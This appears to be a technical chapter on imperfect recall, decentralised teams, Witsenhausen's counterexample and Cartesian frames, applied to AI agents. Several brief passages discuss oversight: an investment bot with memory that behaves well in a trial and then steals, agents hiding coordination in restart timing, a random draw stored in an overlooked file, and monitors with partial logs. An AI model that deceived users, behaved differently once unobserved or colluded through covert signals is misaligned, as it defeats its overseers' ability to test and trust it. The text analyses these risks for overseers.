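With a behavioural strategy, the shooter picks left with probability p the first time and q the second time. She scores with probability pq if the goalkeeper dives right, and (1 − p)(1 − q) if he dives left. The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. She can therefore guarantee a scoring probability of only 1/4, half of what the mixed strategy guarantees. If she could remember her first choice, she could pick a side at random and then repeat it, which is the behavioural strategy that Kuhn's formula produces.

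The loss can also leave game theorists without a Nash equilibrium to predict, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The goalkeeper can hold the shooter to 1/2 by diving at random, but the shooter can secure only 1/4 with behavioural strategies. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium only if these two values are equal, so this game has none in behavioural strategies. It has one in mixed strategies, but they exclude those because carrying the coin's result to the second decision is a form of memory.

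The shooter gains from the shared coin only because she has an opponent. Against chance alone, a mixed strategy's payoff is the average of the payoffs of the deterministic strategies it draws from, so at least one of them does at least as well as the mixture.

### Perfect recall in terms of information fields

In Witsenhausen's model, the shooter is a player with two agents, one for each choice. Number a player's agents in the order in which they act. Write 𝓘ₜ for the information field of agent t, 𝓤ₜ for the events that concern its action, and ∨ for the operation of combining two fields. Perfect recall is then the inclusion

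𝓘ₛ ∨ 𝓤ₛ ⊂ 𝓘ₜ for all s < t.

Perfect recall requires each agent to know everything that the player's earlier agents knew and did. In a finite model, every cell of a later agent must lie inside a single cell of each earlier agent and contain only one of the earlier agent's actions. The shooter's second agent has one cell that contains both "left" and "right", which violates this condition.

Heymann and colleagues define perfect recall more generally, so that the order in which a player's agents act can differ between configurations. Each agent must also know which of the player's other agents have already acted, and in what order. They prove that in a solvable game, perfect recall guarantees an order of play for the player's agents, even though the model doesn't assume one.

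Their version of Kuhn's theorem covers continuous actions and has two halves. One half is that if a player has finitely many agents and perfect recall, then under some technical conditions every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, meaning that the two give the same probabilities over configurations however chance and the other players behave. The proof replaces the mixed strategy one agent at a time, in order, with conditional probabilities like those in Kuhn's formula.

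For the other half, suppose some agent can't distinguish two configurations in which the player's earlier agents knew or did different things. If the player's agents have an order and each has at least two actions, some mixed strategy has no behavioural equivalent. In finite games this covers every failure of perfect recall, so perfect recall is necessary as well as sufficient. With continuous actions, a small technical gap remains between the two halves. Robert Aumann had already extended the first half to players who have continuous actions and may act infinitely often, but only in an order fixed in advance.

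A modeller can therefore find out whether behavioural strategies are enough by checking a set of inclusions. If an inclusion fails, the theorem guarantees that a missing strategy would be useful for *some* purpose, but not necessarily in the game at hand.

### The absent-minded driver

Kuhn's rule that play never passes through an information set twice excludes players who forget that they have already acted. Piccione and Rubinstein dropped the rule and called this kind of forgetting *absentmindedness*. Their example is a man driving home at night along a highway with two exits that look the same. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). At an exit, he can't tell whether he has already passed the other one.

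His deterministic strategies are to leave at any exit, which yields 0, and never to leave, which yields 1. A mixed strategy draws one of the two before he sets off and yields at most 1. But suppose that at each exit he continues with probability p, by a fresh random draw. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

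This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Here the behavioural strategy beats every mixed strategy, the reverse of what happened with the penalty. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with the general result, from 1957, that a behavioural strategy can do better than every deterministic one only if the agent is absent-minded. If the agent is not absent-minded, each information set comes up at most once in a play, so the average payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one set. The agent can therefore replace the random choice at each set, one set at a time, with a deterministic choice that doesn't lower the average payoff.

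Information fields alone can't express the driver's problem. In Witsenhausen's model, each exit would have its own agent, and even if neither agent knew anything, the first could continue and the second could exit, for a payoff of 4. The modeller has to add a rule that both agents use the same strategy, as *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) does for influence diagrams.

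### Should the driver change his mind at an exit?

The driver makes his plan in a bar before setting off, but Piccione and Rubinstein argue that he will want to change it on the road. Suppose first that he can't randomise and has decided never to leave. When he comes to an exit, it seems equally likely to be either, so leaving now appears to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, more than the 1 he planned for. But if he switches to leaving at any exit, he must be at the first one, where leaving is worth 0, so the new plan removes the reason for adopting it.

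Random choice doesn't remove the difficulty. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 meets 1 + 2/3 exits on an average trip, so 60% of the exits he meets are first exits. Let α be his probability that this is the first exit. If he now reconsiders p, his expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

which is greatest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at 0 if that number is negative. With α = 0.6, the best p is 1/3, not 2/3. Yet nothing has happened that he did not expect, since he knew he would come to an exit. If he applied the revised plan on every trip, his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

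Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. Their driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him and takes his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3, so that he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit now. If he leaves, he expects 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he expects 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 1 = 1.6. The two are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan, and 2/3 is the only probability of continuing for which this is true.

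Piccione and Rubinstein's formula lets the driver change his behaviour at this exit and at any later one, but not at an earlier one. The weight α therefore reflects the old plan while the payoffs reflect the new one. A driver who looked for a plan he would not revise in this way would settle on p = 4/9, which is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19. The two calculations differ in what they let the driver control at an exit, and the reply by Aumann and colleagues seems the better account of what he can do there. Piccione and Rubinstein's own paper also shows that the best plan is consistent when the driver treats his other decisions as those of separate selves. They classify the responses to that paper, and reply to some of the points raised, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997).

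Some of the puzzle is that the driver's probabilities change although nothing new has happened. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) discusses this separately. In the bar, a driver who plans to continue at each exit with probability p = 2/3 has a 2/9 chance of getting home, by his own estimate. At an exit, his estimate is 0.6 · 2/9 + 0.4 · 1/3, or 4/15. Milano and Perea offer a later answer in which the driver also reasons about how absent-minded he is. For example, he might fail to recognise only the first exit, or only the second.

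Tewolde and colleagues connect the dispute with two theories of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, the driver treats his choice now as evidence that he makes the same choice at every exit. Under causal decision theory, he considers only what his present choice causes. The plan that is best from the start satisfies both theories, but bad plans can also satisfy causal decision theory. Suppose there are three exits and only the third has a payoff, of 6. A driver who always leaves gets 0. If he stays on the road once, he leaves at the second exit and still gets 0, so he sees no reason to change. Continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit would give him an expected payoff of 8/9.

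For an AI system, Tewolde and colleagues recommend judging any change by its effect on the payoff expected before the start. This suits a developer who chooses a program before it runs. The developer should also check whether the program recalculates its plan at each step, because recalculating with Piccione and Rubinstein's formula would make it do worse than keeping its original plan.

### What each kind of strategy assumes about an AI

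A modeller who chooses a kind of strategy also assumes something about what the AI has available when it acts. The penalty and highway examples illustrate different parts of that assumption.

| What the agent has | Goals the shooter can guarantee | Driver's best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness and no memory | 0 | 1 |
| One random draw, stored and reused | 1/2 | 1 |
| A fresh random draw at each decision | 1/4 | 4/3 |
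| Fresh draws and a count of past decisions | 1/4 | 4 |
| Fresh draws and memory of past actions | 1/2 | 4 |

Playing a mixed strategy requires a random number to remain available from one decision to the next. An AI that loses its working memory between sessions can still play one if it can read the number from a stored file. An overseer who overlooked the file would calculate that a system in the shooter's position can guarantee only a quarter of a goal, when it can guarantee half.

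Behavioural strategies assume fresh randomness at every decision. A program that restarts its random number generator from the same seed on each run violates this assumption because it draws the same number every time. In the driver's position, such a program could not average a payoff of more than 1.

A count of past runs helps the driver a great deal but doesn't help the shooter, who already knows which of her two choices she is making. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude notes and other external aids from their model. An AI agent that can leave itself a note or read a clock may therefore remember more than fits in its context window.

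Copies of a program raise the same issues. Suppose several copies receive the same request, and the result is good only if exactly one of them acts. If the copies are deterministic or share a random seed, they all do the same thing and always fail. If each copy randomizes independently, two copies succeed at most half the time. Ten copies succeed at most 39% of the time, and they reach that maximum when each acts with probability 1/10. If each copy receives a different number, the program can specify that only copy 1 acts, and the copies always succeed.

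### How much forgetting costs

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the ratio of what a player gets with perfect recall to what she gets without it. Perfect recall restores only what the player once knew. In one of the paper's examples, her best payoff is 2/3 without perfect recall, 3/2 with it, and 2 if she also sees a chance event that was always hidden from her. The value of recall is therefore 9/4, not 3. The absent-minded driver gets 4 with perfect recall and 4/3 without it, so the value of recall is 3.

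The ratio has no upper limit. In another example, a player must choose left in the first half of n rounds and right in the second half, and any mistake ends the game with nothing. His memory resets after every round. His best strategy is to toss a coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, or one in 1,024 for ten rounds. A round counter would make success certain. In a third example, a player learns which of n options was picked at random and must name it twice, but has forgotten it by the second time. She succeeds with probability 1/n, and a counter would not help her.

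Berker and colleagues prove that in single-player problems, forgetting can cause a loss only if the agent is absent-minded or chance plays a part. Otherwise the best strategy is deterministic, so an agent that knows its own strategy can work out what it must have done. For a developer with limited memory to allocate, this suggests storing the step number and facts about the outside world before storing the system's own past actions. This is only a rule of thumb, because Berker and colleagues also prove that the general problem of dividing a limited amount of recall is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

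When other players are involved, better memory can hurt everyone. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a customer, Alice, a free trial. If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, it does best to behave honestly throughout, because an attempt to cheat would probably come during the trial and end the relationship. Alice can foresee this, so she trusts it with her money. If the bot has perfect recall, it will behave well during the trial and steal her money afterwards. Alice can foresee this too, so she declines the offer, and both end up worse off. Developers rely on similar reasoning when they want an AI to be unable to tell tests from real use.

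### Why forgetful agents are hard to analyse

If a single player has perfect recall, a computer can find the player's best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Without perfect recall, the payoff can be a complicated polynomial in the agent's probabilities, of which 4p − 3p² is a simple case. Any polynomial over such probabilities is the payoff of some forgetful agent, so a general method for these agents would have to be able to maximise any such polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues recount that even deciding whether a forgetful agent can reach a target payoff or must miss it by some small fixed margin is NP-complete.

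Researchers have looked for easier cases and weaker goals. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends the largest known class of games with imperfect recall that can be solved in polynomial time. That class, called A-loss recall, consists of games in which every loss of memory can be traced to a player forgetting their own actions. Any game without absentmindedness has an equivalent in the class, but there can't be a fast way to find it in every case, because the hard games could then be solved quickly too.

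*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies the weaker goal of finding a strategy that the agent can't improve by changing its behaviour at only one information set. Such a strategy may be much worse than the best one. Suppose an agent must choose left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. The payoff is 2 for "right, right", 1 for "left, left" and 0 otherwise. "Left, left" meets the weaker goal because changing either choice alone reduces the payoff to 0. It would still meet that goal if the payoff for "right, right" were a million.

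Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, used 61 problems to compare a search for the best strategy with methods for reaching only a weaker goal of this kind. Some problems involved AI systems being tested in simulation, and others involved systems that must forget sensitive information, such as a medical program that looks for blood donors and must delete what it learns about unsuitable candidates. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on trees with more than about 100,000 points in the simulation problems and 20,000 in the rest. Methods that improve a strategy step by step handled trees with several million points. The most successful family, regret matching, gives more weight to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. On a simulation problem with about four million points, one version of regret matching took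 7 minutes, while ordinary gradient descent took 45.

In the main comparison, the step-by-step methods found the best strategy in every problem for which the exact solver had established it. But the same researchers also constructed a problem in which all of these methods stop at a strategy arbitrarily far below the best. So on a large problem, the computed payoff is only a lower bound on what a forgetful system can achieve. These methods don't provide an upper bound, which a developer would need to know the most that such a system could gain by misbehaving.

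## Teams whose members know different things

The penalty taker who forgot her first choice lost half her chances because she could not use the same information for both decisions. Two people who want the same result but can't share what they know have the same problem. Marschak and Radner's team theory addresses it, and applies equally to AI agents that work on the same task without shared memory.

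### One payoff, several observers

A *team* has n members and a single payoff. Chance picks a state ω, and member i receives an observation yᵢ. The member's strategy γᵢ turns that observation into an action, uᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ). The members may agree on their strategies in advance, and they look for the combination that maximises

E[payoff(ω, γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ))].

Control engineers usually minimise an expected cost instead, which is equivalent. The members have no conflicting interests, so the only obstacle is that each must obey the same-choice rule for its own observation.

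*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) defines two standards for a solution. A combination of strategies is *team-optimal* if no other combination does better. It is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the result by changing only its own strategy. Every team-optimal combination is also person-by-person optimal, but some person-by-person optimal combinations are not team-optimal.

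Suppose two AI agents each write half of a program, and each must choose the old or the new file format. The team's payoff is as follows.

| | Second agent uses old | Second agent uses new |
|---|---|---|
| First agent uses old | 6 | 0 |
| First agent uses new | 0 | 10 |

If both agents use the old format, either one would reduce the payoff from 6 to 0 by switching alone. This pair of strategies is therefore person-by-person optimal, although the team could get 10. A program that improves one member's strategy at a time would stop there, just as the forgetful agent gets stuck at "left, left".

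### When checking one member at a time is enough

In 1962 Radner identified an important class of teams that don't have this problem. These teams are *static*, meaning that no member's action affects what any member observes. Their cost is a strictly convex quadratic function of the actions, and the state and the observations are jointly Gaussian (they follow a multivariate bell curve). Radner proved that exactly one combination of strategies is then person-by-person optimal, that it is also team-optimal, and that each member's action in it is a linear function of that member's observation, plus a constant if the averages are not zero.

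For example, two power stations have to cover a shortfall θ, measured as a deviation from its usual level, with mean 0 and variance 1. Station i reads yᵢ = θ + vᵢ, where the errors v₁ and v₂ are independent and also have mean 0 and variance 1, and raises its output by uᵢ. The cost is

E[(θ − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂²].

The theorem lets us consider only strategies of the form uᵢ = a·yᵢ. The first station's best action given its reading satisfies 2u₁ = E[θ | y₁] − E[u₂ | y₁]. Half of any reading is error on average, so the right side equals ½y₁ − ½a·y₁. This gives 2a = ½ − ½a, so a = 1/5. The cost is then 0.6, compared with 1 if neither station acts. If both stations could see both readings, each would add (y₁ + y₂)/9, and the cost would be about 0.556.

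The theorem holds because the expected cost is a bowl-shaped function of the members' strategies. If no member can lower the cost alone, the slope is zero in every direction, which happens only at the minimum. The cost in the file-format example is not bowl-shaped, because there are two separate good combinations with worse ones between them.

### Knowing what the earlier members knew

Many teams aren't static, meaning that one member's actions affect what another observes. Suppose an engineer at an upstream dam reads the water level and releases some water. A second engineer downstream then reads her gauge, which depends partly on how much the first engineer released, and opens her gates.

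In 1972 Yu-Chi Ho and K.-C. Chu showed that such a team can still be easy to analyse if the second engineer also has the first one's reading. She knows the strategy they agreed on, so she can calculate how much water he released and subtract its effect from her own reading. The remainder doesn't depend on anyone's action, so the problem becomes static and Radner's theorem applies again. Linear strategies are therefore optimal when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian.

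Ho and Chu's condition requires that if one member's action affects what another sees, directly or through others, the second member knows what the first knew. In Witsenhausen's terms, the first member's information field lies inside the second's. A team that meets this condition has a *partially nested*, or *quasi-classical*, information structure. In a *classical* structure, which is stricter, each member knows everything that all earlier members knew, even if their actions don't affect what that member sees. A team with a classical structure behaves like one agent with perfect recall.

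If the downstream engineer can't see the upstream reading, the structure is *nonclassical*. She can no longer tell how much of the river's flow her colleague released, so her information depends on his strategy. He has a reason to choose his release partly to inform her, which is called *signalling*.

Signalling can occur in very small problems. Suppose one AI agent knows which of two equally likely faults, A or B, has hit a server. It must restart the server, either at once or after a delay that lowers the team's payoff by 1 and does not affect the fault. A second agent sees only when the server restarted and then chooses a repair. The right repair adds 10 to the payoff and the wrong one adds nothing. The agents do best if the first restarts at once for fault A and delays for fault B, and the second infers the fault from the timing. Their average payoff is then 10 − ½ = 9.5.

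If instead the first agent always restarts at once and the second always makes repair A, they average 5. This combination is also person-by-person optimal. The first agent has no reason to accept the loss from a delay that the second ignores, and the second learns nothing from the timing of the restart, which is always immediate.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968, Witsenhausen used a problem with only two decisions to show that linear strategies are not always optimal when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. Until then, control engineers had good reason to expect that they were.

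The initial state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees it exactly and adds u₁, so the state becomes x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller sees y = x₁ + v, where v is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and subtracts u₂. The final state is x₂ = x₁ − u₂, and the cost is

E[k²u₁² + x₂²].

The first controller therefore has perfect information but is penalized for acting. The second can act without penalty, but it has a noisy reading and doesn't know x₀. The structure is nonclassical because u₁ affects y. *Review of the Witsenhausen Problem* (Ho, 2008) describes the difficulty as one of memory, because the problem would be easy for a single controller who made both decisions and remembered the first observation.

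Researchers usually compare strategies at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller does nothing, the second does best to estimate the state as 25/26 of its reading, and the cost is 25/26, or 0.9615. If the first controller cancels the state completely, it pays 0.04 · 25 = 1. A linear strategy lies between these extremes. It multiplies the state by some number t, so that x₁ = t·x₀, and the total cost is

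0.04 · 25 · (1 − t)² + 25t² / (25t² + 1).

*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) gives a closed form for the minimum, 1 − k² = 0.96. Two values of t achieve it, about 0.958 and 0.042. The first controller can leave the state almost untouched or almost cancel it, and either way the team saves less than 0.2% compared with doing nothing.

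These linear strategies are person-by-person optimal, meaning that each is the best reply to the other, as in the example of the old file format. If the second controller multiplies its reading by 0.958, the first controller's best reply is to multiply the state by 0.958, and vice versa.

### How the first controller sends a message

Witsenhausen's better strategy has the first controller move the state to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller now has to distinguish only two possibilities that lie ten units apart, with noise of standard deviation 1, so it almost never gets the answer wrong. Nearly all of the cost comes from the first controller's effort:

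0.04 · E[(5 − |x₀|)²] ≈ 0.404.

The total cost is also about 0.404, less than half that of the best linear strategy. Moving the state to ±4 instead takes less effort, and the second controller still gets the sign wrong only about three times in 100,000. Zhu and Başar put the cost of the best two-point strategy at about 0.3648.

A linear strategy can't do this because it only stretches or shrinks the bell curve of possible states, so the second controller still faces a continuous range of values that the noise blurs together. The two-point strategy separates the possible values by much more than the noise. The first controller helps more by making the state easier for the second controller to estimate than by making it smaller.

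With only two points, the first controller has to move a state of 12 a long way to reach 4, so it makes sense to allow more points. Suppose the first controller moves the state to the nearest multiple of 7, and the second rounds its reading to the nearest multiple of 7. The second controller makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds 3.5 in either direction, about once in 2,150 tries. The first controller's effort adds about 0.163 to the loss and the mistakes add about 0.023, for a total of 0.186.

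Numerical searches have refined this idea. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering, 2025) notes that the near-optimal strategies they find look like a staircase with slightly sloping steps. The slope reduces effort because the first controller need not move each state all the way to the middle of its step, and it gets steeper as effort is penalized more heavily. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reached an objective value of 0.166925. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reported 0.166897, which appears to be the lowest published figure.

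| Strategy when k = 0.2 and σ = 5 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| First controller cancels the state | 1 |
| First controller does nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear strategy | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen's two-point strategy, ±5 | 0.4043 |
| Best two-point strategy | 0.3648 |
| Both controllers round to multiples of 7 | 0.186 |
| Best strategy known | 0.1669 |
| Second controller also knows x₀ | 0 |

### Why nobody has an exact solution

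Witsenhausen himself later found a way to rewrite the problem as a static team. The trick is to treat y as pure noise, unaffected by the first controller, and to multiply the cost by the factor

exp(x₁y − x₁²/2),

which corrects the probabilities. The rewritten problem has the same strategies and the same expected costs. But Radner's theorem still doesn't apply, because multiplying by this factor destroys the bowl shape. The rewritten form is nevertheless useful for proofs. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) uses it to justify approximating the problem with finite models.

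Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when linear strategies are optimal. If σ is at most ½, they are optimal however small the penalty on effort is. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k reaches a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so the penalty on effort would have to be nearly a hundred times as large as in the standard case for a linear strategy to be optimal.

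Lu and Li proved that, below the threshold, no formula built from finitely many arithmetic operations, exponentials and logarithms can give an exactly optimal strategy for the first controller, even if it uses different expressions on finitely many intervals. A simple formula could still come very close to optimal, and the staircase strategies may well do so.

Zhu and Başar studied a longer chain of three controllers, in which the middle one must read its predecessor's signal and send another to its successor with the same action. They restricted the first two controllers to linear strategies and, with the standard values at both steps, found three combinations that no small adjustment can improve. In the best of them, the first two controllers share the work, and the loss is about 0.901. In the other two, the first controller does nearly everything or leaves nearly everything to the last,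 and the loss is 0.958. A slightly larger or smaller initial variance makes the best linear plan switch from one type to another. When somebody tunes a chain of AI agents by small adjustments, the starting point can therefore determine the result.

Signalling is more effective when the controllers face many copies of the problem at once. In *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder*, Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust (2025) let the second controller observe a long series of readings before it estimates any of the states. With a state variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.15, an average squared effort of 0.383 is enough for its estimation error to approach zero as the series grows. The single-shot strategies they compared needed an effort of 1, which amounts to cancelling the state.

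### Treating the group as one agent

A model that treats a group of cooperating AI agents as one agent with all its members' knowledge is much easier to analyze, but it includes strategies that the members can't carry out.

Suppose two AI agents watch separate alarms, each of which sounds independently with probability one half. Without communicating, each agent has to choose one of two servers. The service stays up if they choose different servers when both alarms sound and the same server otherwise. If both agents always choose the first server, they succeed in three of the four equally likely cases, and no strategy does better. To succeed whenever the first alarm is silent, the second agent must make the same choice whether or not its own alarm sounds. By the same argument, the first agent must also ignore its alarm. But then they choose the same server even when both alarms sound. A single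 agent that saw both alarms could succeed every time, so a model that pools the two agents' observations would overstate their maximum reliability as 100% instead of 75%.

In Witsenhausen's problem the error is larger. If a model assumes that the second controller also knows x₀, the best plan is for the first controller to do nothing and the second to calculate the state exactly and cancel it, which gives a cost of 0. An engineer who trusted this model would set the real first controller to do nothing. The real second controller has only its noisy reading, so the cost would be at least 0.9615, nearly six times that of the best known strategy. As with strategy fusion, the plan relies on knowledge that the later decision-maker won't have.

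The pooled model also leaves out signalling, because it assumes the agents already share everything they know. In the server-repair example, it predicts an average payoff of 10 and no delays. An overseer who used it would mistake the delays for errors and fail to see that they are messages. The overseer might also hide the restart times from the second agent, expecting no effect, and the payoff would fall from 9.5 to 5. If the two agents were cooperating on something harmful, an overseer relying on this model would miss the channel they were using.

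If a team faces only chance and no opponent, the value computed by pooling its members' information is an upper limit on what the team can achieve. An overseer can use this limit as a cautious estimate of how much a group of agents could accomplish by colluding. It is less suitable when the overseer relies on the group to do a job well, because the group may fall short of it. For example, several AI monitors that each read part of a log may all miss something that a single monitor with the whole log would catch. A human overseer who works alongside them is another team member with a partial view.

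### Deciding what to communicate

The pooled model would be correct if the agents shared everything they knew before every decision without spending time or money. Real communication takes both, so the agents also have to decide what to share. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) examines when a computer can solve this problem in a reasonable time.

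The starting point is a decentralised POMDP, which is a POMDP with several agents that share a reward. A single agent can plan with its belief about the state, but a team member's best action also depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they have seen. The number of strategy combinations grows extremely fast. With two possible observations and two actions at each of four steps, a member may face 30 observation histories and has 2³⁰, or about a billion, strategies. Two members have about 10¹⁸ combinations.

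Planning for such teams is NEXP-hard in general. It is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no method can solve all cases in polynomial time. If the agents share all their information, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP, which is easier but still PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Ho recounts that Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed the discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem to be NP-complete.

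Liu and colleagues divide each step in two. The agents first decide what to share, incurring a penalty for sharing, and then choose their actions. The researchers classify each problem by what the agents know before any optional sharing. To make planning easier, they also assume that the agents' combined observations reveal a reasonable amount about the state.

Even so, finding a near-optimal strategy remains PSPACE-hard if the initial structure is nonclassical. Intuitively, agents share little when communication is heavily penalized, so the structure stays nonclassical. Starting with a quasi-classical structure helps, but sharing can stop it from being quasi-classical. If an agent may use its private information when deciding whether to send something, its decision becomes a signal, and the problem is NP-hard again.

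To prevent this, Liu and colleagues require each agent to decide what to share using only information that all agents already have in common, though the message itself can still contain private information. They also require that agents not share or use past actions that had no effect on the state, since these could also carry signals, and that the other agents' observations be informative enough to reflect the effect of any one agent's action. They show that dropping either of these last two conditions can make the problem hard again.

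Under these conditions, optional sharing preserves the quasi-classical structure. After some further steps, what the agents can infer from their common information no longer depends on which strategies they used earlier, so a planner doesn't have to consider all the past strategies. For several types of problem, Liu and colleagues obtain algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Some versions of the algorithms use a known model, and others are for agents that have to learn the model from experience.

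However, the restriction on communication can reduce the reward a team can achieve. Suppose an agent checks each day for a danger that occurs one day in ten, and each message to its partner reduces the team's reward by 1. If the agent sends a message only when it finds the danger, it reduces the reward by 0.1 a day on average, and its partner can infer from silence that there is no danger. Under the restriction, the agent can't let its finding determine whether it sends a message. To keep its partner equally well informed, it must report every day, which reduces the reward by 1 a day. The algorithms find the best strategy among those that obey the restriction, so a developer who uses them to estimate what a team of agents could achieve may underestimate it.

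## Cartesian frames: observation as the ability to make choices conditional

The models described so far start with what a decision-maker knows and derive the strategies it can follow. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) instead starts with a list of the agent's options and derives from it what the agent can observe.

Cartesian frames were meant to avoid fixing the boundary between agent and environment in advance. A company, one of its departments or a single employee can each count as the agent, with everything else as the environment. A modeler who gives the agent fixed inputs and outputs has to choose one of these views at the start.

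### A matrix of options and worlds

A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world, written a · e, to each pair (a, e). A finite frame is a matrix with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in every cell. An option can be a single act or a whole strategy. The frame contains no payoffs or probabilities.

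Suppose somebody decides whether to take an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

An event is a set of worlds. The agent can *observe* an event S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a that follows a₀ if S holds and a₁ if it doesn't. More exactly, for every e in E,

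- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

The agent in the table can't observe rain, because no row has "umbrella, rain" in the first column and "no umbrella, sun" in the second. If the person looks out of the window first, the frame gains two rows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
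| Take it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Now the agent can observe rain, because for any two rows, the table also contains a row with the first row's rain entry and the second row's sun entry.

Garrabrant defines control in a similar way. An agent can *ensure* an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside it. The agent *controls* an event if it can do both. The person without a window controls whether they have an umbrella, and the person with a window also controls whether their umbrella matches the weather.

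### Why an agent can't observe what it controls

If an agent can observe S, every column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Suppose some column e did not, so that a₀ · e is outside S and a₁ · e is inside. The agent would need an option a that gives the same result as a₀ if S holds and the same result as a₁ otherwise. If a · e were in S, it would have to equal a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e were outside S, it would have to equal a₁ · e, which is inside. Both cases are contradictory, so no such option can exist.

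If the agent controls S, one of its rows lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside, so every column contains a world in S and a world outside it. An agent therefore can't observe anything it controls, provided the frame has at least one column.

Whatever an agent observes can't depend on its choice, which suggests an order in time even though frames don't represent time explicitly. But an agent that acts repeatedly can learn things between its choices. Suppose Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef sees hers and picks the third. Yosef has eight strategies. He can't observe the second digit under the definition, because his first digit can't depend on it.

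To describe the agent's position later on, the modeller moves the agent's first choice into the environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) call this *externalising* in a paper also titled *Cartesian Frames*. The remaining agent picks only the third digit. It has 16 strategies, one for each way of making that digit depend on the first two, and it can observe the second digit. As the modeller externalises more of an agent's past choices, the set of events the agent controls can only shrink, and the set it can observe can only grow.

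### A bystander and a meteor

A bystander whose choices make no difference has a frame with one row. Combining any two of the bystander's options gives that same row, so every event is observable under the definition. An agent that picks the whole world, including the weather, has a frame with one column. It controls every event that is neither certain nor impossible, but can observe none of them.

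Here, observing an event means only that the agent has all the options it would have if its choices could depend on the event. These results seem backwards if observing is taken to mean receiving a signal.

Suppose a meteor could strike before the umbrella carrier is born. This adds a third column to the four-row frame, with the same world, "meteor", in every row. The agent's choice makes no difference in that column, so it trivially has the conditional options it needs to count as observing the meteor, even though the meteor prevented its birth. The agent also no longer controls anything. For example, it can't ensure that it has an umbrella, because there is no umbrella in the meteor world. It can ensure "umbrella or meteor", but it can't prevent that, because the meteor might strike. If the modeller assumes there is no meteor and deletes the column, the agent controls the same events as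 before.

The word "observes" therefore needs care in a safety argument. If a model gives an AI system only one option in some circumstance, the system counts as observing that circumstance even if no sensor could detect it.

### Frames don't enforce information limits

The doctor from the first example is a test case. Suppose a careless modeller lists the three options the doctor has without a diagnosis and adds a fourth, "give a in condition A and b in condition B".

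The definition of a frame doesn't rule this out. The mistake doesn't show up in the list of observables either, because observing the condition would require all nine combinations and the frame has only four rows. The doctor still counts as observing nothing, yet she has an option worth 10 in both conditions, and a program that looked for the best row would choose it. So a frame in which the agent observes nothing can still contain strategies it could never carry out.

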